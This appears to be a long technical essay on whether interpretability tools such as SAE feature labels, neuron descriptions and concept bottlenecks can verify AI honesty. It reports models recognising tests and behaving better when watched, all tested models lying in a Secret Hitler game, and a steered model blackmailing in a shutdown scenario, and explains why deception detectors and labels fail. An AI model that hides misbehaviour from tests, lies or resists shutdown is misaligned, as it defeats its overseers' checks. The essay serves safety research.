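With $m = 0.08$, a model that never recognises tests has a 1.5 per cent chance of passing 50 in a row. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, its chance is 96 per cent. If it recognises them all, it passes every test, as a safe model would. More tests of the same kind then add no evidence of safety, and the 3,000 honest answers from the earlier calculation no longer put an upper limit on how often the model is dishonest in ordinary use.

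Behaviour can also mislead when the model isn't reacting to the test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a set of cybersecurity questions to test "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Both produce a low score, but hidden knowledge might come back. Examining individual neurons helped the researchers tell the difference.

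### Explanations need a record too

Defenders of testing reply that people can trust an explanation only by testing it. In the Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, the direction labelled "evaluation awareness" might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it may have caused the 8 per cent instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't believe this happened but says researchers must check for it. One check would be to subtract the same direction when the model has no reason to suspect a test, and see whether it misbehaves more then too.

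The same is true of explanations in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be true. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read the descriptions did better than those with other tools. Without such results there would be little reason to believe the descriptions, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that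 the describing model can invent thoughts.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that looking inside a model is more rigorous in itself, an assumption that Google DeepMind's researchers say they once made and have dropped. However, it doesn't make internal evidence redundant. Researchers can test a detector on planted-behaviour models, where they know the answer, and then use it on a model whose behaviour they can't take at face value. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of unsafe models and an internal detector misses 30 per cent. If the two fail independently, together they miss

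$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06,$$

or 6 per cent. If every unsafe model that passes the behavioural tests also escapes the detector, they still miss 20 per cent and the detector has added nothing. The value of internal evidence depends on how far its failures are separate from those of ordinary tests. The detector's own record also has the limitation that London's critics would recognise, since planted-behaviour models may differ from models that became unsafe by accident.

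### Judging labelled components by what they add

People who hold this view see a labelled component as one tool among several. They think developers should use it where it beats simpler methods, but shouldn't claim insight just because people can read it. Comparisons with simpler methods have had mixed results so far.

| Readable component | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features as a classifier on unfamiliar data (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary probes | Mostly no better |
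| SAE features for suppressing evaluation awareness (Google DeepMind) | Direction from one pair of prompts | No better |
| Neurons for detecting harmful text (Shone and Dunlap) | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Neurons for detecting harmful text (Shone and Dunlap) | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Neurons for steering (Shone and Dunlap) | Trained steering methods | About as good |
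| Written descriptions of activity for auditing (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Other auditing tools | Better |

Readable components work best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. If they do know, a method trained on examples of the target usually works as well or better. Neurons need no further training or labelled examples, which could justify using them even where they only match the alternatives.

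A developer who wants an honest model already knows what to test for, so they can compare training methods fairly. They could train one model with the SAE feature's score as a reward, a second with an ordinary honesty probe's score, and a third with another model's judgement of whether each answer is true, then run the same held-out checks on all three. If the SAE feature gives the best results, the developer should use it and report the margin, without counting the feature's "honesty" label as further evidence.

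In practice, the label is hard to ignore so completely, because it influences which tests people run. A developer who believes the feature represents honesty will probably test the model on factual questions. One who suspects it represents caution will also check whether the model still gives plain answers. So even a developer who trusts only the test record has reason to find out what the feature does.

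## Whether a label says what its feature does

A developer who wants to reward honesty has to choose a feature to reward. A large SAE may contain several features with suitable labels, and some labels come with a score, which usually measures how well the label predicts when the feature fires. A label can score very well even if its feature misses nearly every lie.

### How researchers score labels

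One common method is simulation, in which a language model uses the label alone to estimate the feature's activity on each token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the estimates $\hat{a}$ and the real activity $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat{a}, a)}{\sigma_{\hat{a}}\,\sigma_{a}}$$

A perfect label scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. The test is demanding. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote labels for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the labels accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

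The other common method, detection, is easier. A language model acting as judge receives a mixture of passages and uses the label to pick out those that activate the feature. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy for its descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, when the other passages were random text.

The meaning of 95 per cent accuracy depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires strongly on 1 per cent of passages, and the judge misses 5 per cent of those and wrongly picks 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the neuron fires strongly on 100, and the judge picks 95 of them. It also picks 495 of the other 9,900, so only 95 of its 590 choices, or 16 per cent, are right.

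Random text also makes the test easier, because most of it has nothing to do with the label. A judge could use the label "deception" to separate crime novels from recipes even if the feature responded to crime instead. To tell whether the feature responds to deception or to crime, researchers would need text that involves one but not the other, such as an account of a burglary in which nobody deceives anyone.

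Both methods start from the label and check when the feature fires. A developer who wants to catch or penalise lies has to take known lies and count how many activate the feature.

### A good label on a poor lie detector

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A feature labelled "deception" fires on 60 of the answers, and 5 of those are lies.

| | Lies | Truthful answers | Total |
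|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 95 | 845 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose that 54 of the 60 answers discuss deception, for example by explaining how phishing emails work or summarising the plot of *Othello*, and that only 6 of the other 940 do. A judge who uses the label to pick out answers about deception will be right about 54 of the 60 answers that activate the feature (90 per cent) and 934 of the 940 that don't (99 per cent). The average is about 95 per cent, which is an excellent detection score. The top 20 passages would probably all be about deception too.

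As a lie detector, the same feature is useless:

$$\text{share of lies found} = \frac{5}{100} = 5\%, \qquad \text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{5}{60} \approx 8\%$$

A tenth of the answers are lies, so 60 answers chosen at random would contain 6 lies on average, one more than the feature found. The feature's overall accuracy makes this easy to miss. It classifies 850 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but a detector that never fired would get 900 right.

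If the developer subtracts this feature's activity from the reward, 55 of the 60 answers that lose reward are truthful. The model learns to avoid the subject of fraud, and training does not penalize 95 of the 100 lies. The feature's average activity also falls, so the developer may well report a reduction in deception.

The label "deception" is accurate in one sense, because the feature responds to deception as a subject. "Text about deception" would have been a better label, since "deception" alone can mean either talking about lies or telling them. A developer is likely to assume it means telling them, which is the meaning that matters for safety.

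### Lying in a game while "deception" features stay inactive

Something similar seems to happen in real models. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden teams and one of them is secretly the dictator. Each model received an invented transcript that put it in the sixth round as the Fascist leader. The other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who lies. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, but may win if it claims to be a Liberal.

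All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. They came from every major family, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's models. The researchers also renamed the teams to check that the political words weren't causing the lying. All six models they tested with teams called Snails and Slugs lied at least once, and models also lied when the teams had names such as Day and Night or Truthers and Liars.

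They then looked at features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The features had automatic labels, and several of them looked relevant:

| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
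| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |

The four inactive features also stayed inactive on selected examples from an earlier study in which a model posing as a stock trader hides its insider trading.

Next, the researchers tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire. They found more than 100 features with labels related to deception, but turning them down to the minimum didn't help. Given the role of Slugmaster, the model still claimed, "I am a Snail." Even the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" made no difference at its minimum or maximum. Turning down "Bananas and banana-related concepts" could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked for at least some features.

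The difference between bananas and lies probably arises because labellers see only passages of text. They can see that a passage mentions bananas, but they can't tell that "I am a Snail" is a lie without knowing which role the model had. An honest Snail would write the same sentence. So even if a feature fires when the model lies, its top passages may look unrelated and it may get some other label. Features labelled "deception" will tend to be those that respond to explicit talk of deception.

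DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few for meaningful error bars, and describe their findings as preliminary. "Lied at least once" is also an easy criterion to meet. A model that lies in 10 per cent of trials has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30, since $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$. The result shows that models from every family can lie in this situation, but not how often they do.

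Another problem is that players of hidden-role games are supposed to bluff. A model might represent bluffing as playing a part and keeping a secret, which would fit the one feature that did fire. If so, the inactive "deception" features might still fire on a lie told to a real user. The insider-trading examples are some evidence against this, but the researchers picked only a few of them.

*The Secret Agenda* also reports a more encouraging result that doesn't depend on labels. The researchers gave a version of Llama 70B 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. The SAE features as a whole formed visibly separate clusters for trading and refusing. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and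 "Quantity fields in structured data", and an answer that places an order naturally contains more of this material than a refusal does. The clusters may therefore reflect only a difference in subject matter, and the researchers didn't turn them into a detector and test it on new cases.

### Using every feature at once

A single feature may be a poor lie detector even if the SAE as a whole contains the necessary information. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on all the features together and compared them with probes on the model's raw activity. The researchers expected the features to isolate deception at least as cleanly as the raw activity does, because SAEs are meant to separate concepts that overlap there.

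They used Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For training, they took 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset with three kinds of deceptive answer: fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for a simple linear probe:

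| Kind of lie | Raw activity | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading a user about itself, such as whether it is an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, which it has been told to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Across six types of probe and all four tests, the SAE features did better than raw activity in 5 comparisons, worse in 16 and equally well in 3. Most of the differences are small, and Moustafa and colleagues didn't test their statistical significance. The results give a developer no reason to expect a probe to find lies more reliably just because it uses SAE features.

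The table also shows that neither kind of probe learned to recognise lying in general. On lies about dangerous knowledge, the scores are below 0.5, so the probes tended to rate lies as more honest than true answers. In a separate experiment on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on raw activity from an early layer scored 0.14 on the same kind of lie. A developer who labelled that probe's direction "deception" and penalised it would have rewarded the model for such lies.

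Mistral's activity did contain information about whether it had lied. The researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained another probe on its activity at that point. The probe scored 0.94 when trained on half of the examples of lies about dangerous knowledge and tested on the other half. So the earlier failure came from applying a direction learned from one kind of lie to another. The researchers suggest that the mismatch between DolusChat's synthetic examples and the test prompts contributed to the reversal. They conclude that a single detector for all lies is probably unrealistic and propose using several specialised ones.

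### Labels that change with the text

Problems with labels are older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from four collections of text through the model and recorded which ones activated a given neuron most strongly. The top sentences from one collection often had an obvious pattern in common, but the top sentences for the same neuron from another collection had a different one. A researcher with only one collection would have labeled the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the label.

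"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the texts and partly to the shape of BERT's internal space. Each collection of texts contains only a small part of the range of sentences possible in English. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent a particular concept. The same illusion arose for directions that combined several neurons.

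A label that fits an honesty feature in one setting can be wrong in another. Suppose a developer labels the feature using customer-service conversations, in which the most honest answers happen to apologize for mistakes. The feature may be responding to the apologies. If so, the label will seem accurate until the model starts answering medical questions, where honest answers seldom contain an apology.

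*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in features that researchers associate with reasoning. The team started with features that are more active when a model reasons step by step than when it writes ordinary text. They could activate many of these features by inserting a few of the words that go with each one into text that contained no reasoning. For others, they used a language model to write passages without reasoning that activated the feature and rephrased reasoning that didn't. A developer who rewarded a model for activating such a feature might get one that writes "wait" and "therefore" more often without reasoning any better.

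### Features that come from the method

A label can also accurately describe a feature that reflects nothing the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic pipeline for writing and scoring labels gave similar scores to features from both sets of models.

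Even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one word or a few related ones. The label "fires on the word 'bank'" is then correct, but it describes a pattern in the text that the random network passes along without doing anything useful with it. A high average label score therefore can't show that a trained model's features are meaningful, though they may be. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the scores with those of a random model and checking how abstract the features are. A feature for "honesty" should be harder to obtain from random weights than a feature for "bank".

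The features an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs several times on the same model and text, changing only those numbers. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between different starts. The overlap was larger for SAEs trained with the kind of penalty that Templeton and colleagues used than for a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

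Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, and that nobody should treat its features as the complete list of concepts the model uses. This matters more for an audit than for a developer who only wants a working detector. If one SAE contains a "flattery" feature and another doesn't, an auditor who happened to use the second could miss flattery in the training data. Repeating the audit with several SAEs would reduce this risk but take several times as much work.

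### Absorption

Even a feature with the right label can have gaps that follow directly from the SAE's loss. Take a simplified case in which every dishonest answer moves the model's activity along a direction $\mathbf{p}$, and dishonest answers that flatter the user also move it along $\mathbf{c}$. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. For a flattering lie, the activity is

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}.$$

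An SAE with one feature for dishonesty and one for flattery would rebuild this perfectly with both features active at strength 1. The penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. But the SAE can do better if it gives the flattery feature the direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. That feature alone now rebuilds the activity perfectly, and the penalty is only

$$\lambda \,\|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}\|_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

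For this to work, the dishonesty feature must be inactive on flattering lies. The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of its input with $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$, which gives $(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{p} = 1$ on a plain lie and $(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = 0$ on a flattering one. The SAE then does no worse on plain lies, and its penalty on flattering lies is about 30 per cent lower.

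Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the narrow feature absorbs part of the broad one. They found it by studying spelling, where the right answer is always known. For example, a feature that seems to fire on words beginning with S may not fire on "short", because a feature for the word "short" has taken over that information. They found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

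Absorption is hard to spot because everything the dishonesty feature fires on is dishonest. Its top passages all fit its label, and its detection score would also look perfect if the judge were given only plain lies and random text. But a developer who penalised the feature would not be penalising flattering lies, which preference training already tends to encourage.

### Why firing and steering come apart

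All of these problems concern when a feature fires. What the feature does to the model's output is a separate matter, because the two depend on different sets of numbers. The encoder weights $\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i$ determine when feature $i$ fires. Adding $\alpha$ units of the feature moves the model's activity along $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, and for a small push the score of the output token $y$ changes by about

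$$\Delta \ell_y \approx \alpha \,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \ell_y \cdot \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \ell_y$ depends on everything that the later layers do with the activity. If this gradient is at right angles to the feature's direction, a small push along that direction does not change the token's score, however reliably the feature fires. A label written from the passages where the feature fires most strongly does not take the gradient into account. For example, the conflict-avoidance direction that Bhalla and colleagues tested detected its trait very well but hardly controlled it.

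In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features fired on the same token, and both seemed to be about green because their top passages were similar and the words they directly promoted were nearly all versions of "green". Turning down one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but turning down the other had no effect.

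To find out why, the researchers listed the later features that each one feeds into, ranked by the strength of the connection combined with how often the two features are active together. The feature that had shown no effect fed into features for writing colours as codes in web pages. The other fed into features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore asked the model for the code for green, and turning down the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the feature did have an effect, but only on questions that its original description didn't point to.

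They then repeated the exercise on 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from the most to the least likely to have the effect. If the right feature has rank $r$ among $n$ candidates, the error is

$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect choice and averages 0.5 for guessing.

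| What Claude Opus 4.7 saw for each feature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top passages, Claude did barely better than chance. Its error of 0.457 means it ranked the right feature 2.8 on average in a group of five, where guessing would average 3. With all the information, the average rank improved to 2.4. The researchers chose groups of features that looked alike, so top passages are presumably a better guide in ordinary cases. The sample was also very small, at 10 groups. But a developer searching a large SAE for "honesty" will often find several similar candidates.

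One of Anthropic's examples, much closer to safety work, uses a well-known test in which a model discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail him. The researchers found several features that seemed to be about desperation and turned each one up, but only one made the model blackmail him. That feature fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it.

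This is the same distinction between topic and act that undermined the invented "deception" feature. Connections to later features might help a developer tell the two apart before using a feature in training. But the desperation example is a single case, and turning a feature up shows only that forcing it to be active can cause blackmail, not that the model would use it if it blackmailed someone without steering. Turning down a feature that is already active, as in the grass example, is better evidence of what the model normally relies on.

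Another approach is to search directly for features that affect the output and use labels only to describe them. *Control Reinforcement Learning* trains a second system to choose which SAE feature to amplify at each token, with rewards that depend on how the output changes. In Gemma 2 2B, this improved results on tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety, and logged every intervention. The log shows which features changed the answers, but explaining why still requires relying on their labels.

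### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Absorption and the dependence on random starts are faults of the SAE, not of the model it describes. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata proposes reading the model's own neurons instead of using an SAE. Researchers largely gave up on reading single neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts together to save space, seemed to explain why.

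Cammarata helped establish that view and now thinks he and others misread the evidence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with him in MIT Technology Review, reports that he re-examined the model and found that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had presented as the original example of superposition. The circuit appeared to store information about cars in a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it, but he now finds that no later neuron reads that combination.

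He thinks most neurons that look tangled grew by what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. He attributes the rest of InceptionV1's confusing neurons mainly to its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had originally found almost none.

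Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in language models have one main job, but this depends on what counts as one job. He admits that the number changes with how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He says readers shouldn't rely too heavily on the number. Being good at finding connections is also a risk, because a determined reader can link almost any two things. The V shape that cats and cars share is a real explanation only if the neuron also responds to V shapes on other objects.

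Tigges and colleagues ran the kind of test this requires in their companion paper, published in November. Research agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Besides the detection test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its real activity with values that a judge had estimated from the description alone. On passages where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The judge could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

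The 73 per cent is better evidence than a detection score because it measures whether a description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. A description that was right about 95 per cent of passages but wrong about the few that mattered would score poorly on this measure. The researchers also describe each neuron's role in a circuit, including what drives it and which later neurons use its output, so their descriptions cover some of what the top-activating passages leave out.

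Other work supports parts of Goodfire's position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. They report in a companion piece that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviour.

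However, one of their examples shows that neurons have the same labelling problem as SAE features. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model is asked about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John. The inputs that activate the neuron seem to concern two unrelated subjects, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

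### Objections to "already clean"

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay claims too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, said that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models is understood, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent don't necessarily conflict, since knowing what each neuron does is only a start on understanding the whole model.

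*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), raises a more specific objection, that Goodfire's results depend on which texts its researchers used, a problem the BERT study also showed. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A label that holds for 10 billion tokens of ordinary text may still fail on unusual inputs, which safety researchers care about most.

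The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, called experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. That suggests a person could ignore most neurons. A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them:

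| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The number rose with model size in all four families of ordinary models that the group tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one family. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

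These measurements affect how useful correct labels would be. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained. If the same were true of the largest Gemma model, about 5,700 to 11,400 of the neurons it needs for a single token would have no good explanation. The measurements don't test whether any label is right, and the group still plans a separate study of the 90 per cent claim.

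Averages over all neurons also reveal little about honesty in particular. Many neurons respond to something visible in the text, such as a place name or a programming term, and a judge can check their labels by reading the text. The label "Fires when the model writes something it represents as false" is much harder to check, because the judge would need to know what the model represents as false. To score such a label, researchers need answers they already know to be lies, as in the Snail game, and must count how many the neuron misses.

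## Whether the behaviour stays in the labelled part of the model

Labelled parts of a model explain a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on them and they carry the information their labels describe. For example, a feature can be correctly labelled "honesty" while other parts of the model produce most of its honest answers. A developer who credits that feature for the model's honesty would be wrong.

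The most direct way to keep the behaviour in the labelled part of the model is to build the model with no other route to its output. Researchers began building image models this way well before anyone tried it with large language models.

### Answering only through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that work in two stages. For a knee X-ray, the first stage $g$ predicts a number for each of ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage $f$ predicts how severe the arthritis is from those ten numbers alone. If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct that number and get a new prediction.

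Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, $f$ learns from the concept values that human experts recorded. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

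where $y$ is the correct answer, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

The design did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the joint model had an average error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. When identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time and the ordinary network 17.5 per cent. The models also predicted the concepts accurately, which Koh and colleagues took as a sign that their concepts matched the human ones.

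### How 0.83 and 0.81 can carry a message

A concept score can be accurate and still contain information its label doesn't mention. Suppose a model has to classify arthritis as severe or moderate in two patients who both have a bone spur, and the older patient's is severe while the younger one's is moderate. Age isn't on the list of concepts, but the first stage can estimate it from the X-ray.

The first stage gives the older patient a bone-spur score of 0.83 and the younger one 0.81. To a radiologist, both scores mean "probably a bone spur", and both are right. But the second stage receives the exact numbers, and it can learn the rule

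$$P(\text{severe}) = \sigma\big(500\,(\hat{c} - 0.82)\big).$$

This gives 0.993 for a score of 0.83 and 0.007 for a score of 0.81. In this example of leakage, the second decimal place of a score labelled "bone spur" carries the patient's age.

Joint training encourages this hidden code. Lowering the younger patient's score from 0.83 to 0.81 raises the concept loss from $-\ln 0.83 \approx 0.186$ to $-\ln 0.81 \approx 0.211$, an increase of about 0.024. If the second stage couldn't tell the patients apart, its task loss would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for each of them, but with the code it is about 0.007. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is very large.

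The leak also makes the radiologist's corrections unreliable. If she correctly confirms the younger patient's bone spur by setting the score to 1, the second stage predicts severe arthritis with certainty, which is a worse answer than it gave before the correction.

A language model with an "honesty" variable could have the same fault. The variable might be 0.83 when a question looks like a test and 0.81 when it doesn't, and the rest of the model might produce truthful answers only when the value is 0.83. The model's honesty would then depend entirely on the labelled variable, but an auditor who read both values as "about 0.8" would miss the difference.

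### Experiments with too few concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used the same knee X-ray data as Koh and colleagues and repeated the experiment for each of the ten concepts. One fact about a knee shouldn't be enough to grade arthritis well, so a model that still did well had to be getting information from elsewhere.

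| Prediction made from | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Experts' own concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did far better than a predictor that knew the concept's true value. It did almost as well as with all ten, and its best result matched the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for a network with no concepts. The single number was labelled as one clinical finding, but the model evidently used it to pass on a general estimate of the patient's arthritis.

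Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. They also traced which parts of bird photographs each concept depended on and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. That evidence is weaker because they suspect the tracing methods are poorly suited to these models.

Sequential training leaks too, although it seems safer than joint training because the first stage learns its concepts without any signal from the second. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only the concepts would have been right 50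 per cent of the time, but theirs was right 69 per cent of the time.

The leak comes from using a continuous concept score, which measures how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the score roughly preserves the order of the images along the direction in which they vary most. Position along that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy, although nothing in training had encouraged the leak.

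Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing information. Their task depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, of which they labelled two. A jointly trained model with only one slot for each labelled concept scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the true values of those two concepts allow only 0.875. The extra slot was meant to capture the third concept, but it didn't do so consistently across repeated runs, and the labelled slots still contained information about other concepts.

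Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated failed as well. Two quantities can be uncorrelated even though one completely determines the other. If $X$ is equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(X, X^2) = \mathbb{E}[X^3] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 0,$$

yet anyone who knows $X$ also knows $X^2$.

### Attempts to close the leak

Researchers have since defined leakage more precisely. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ give about the answer $y$ beyond what the true concepts $c$ already give:

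$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time has removed at least 0.11 bits of that uncertainty, all through leakage.

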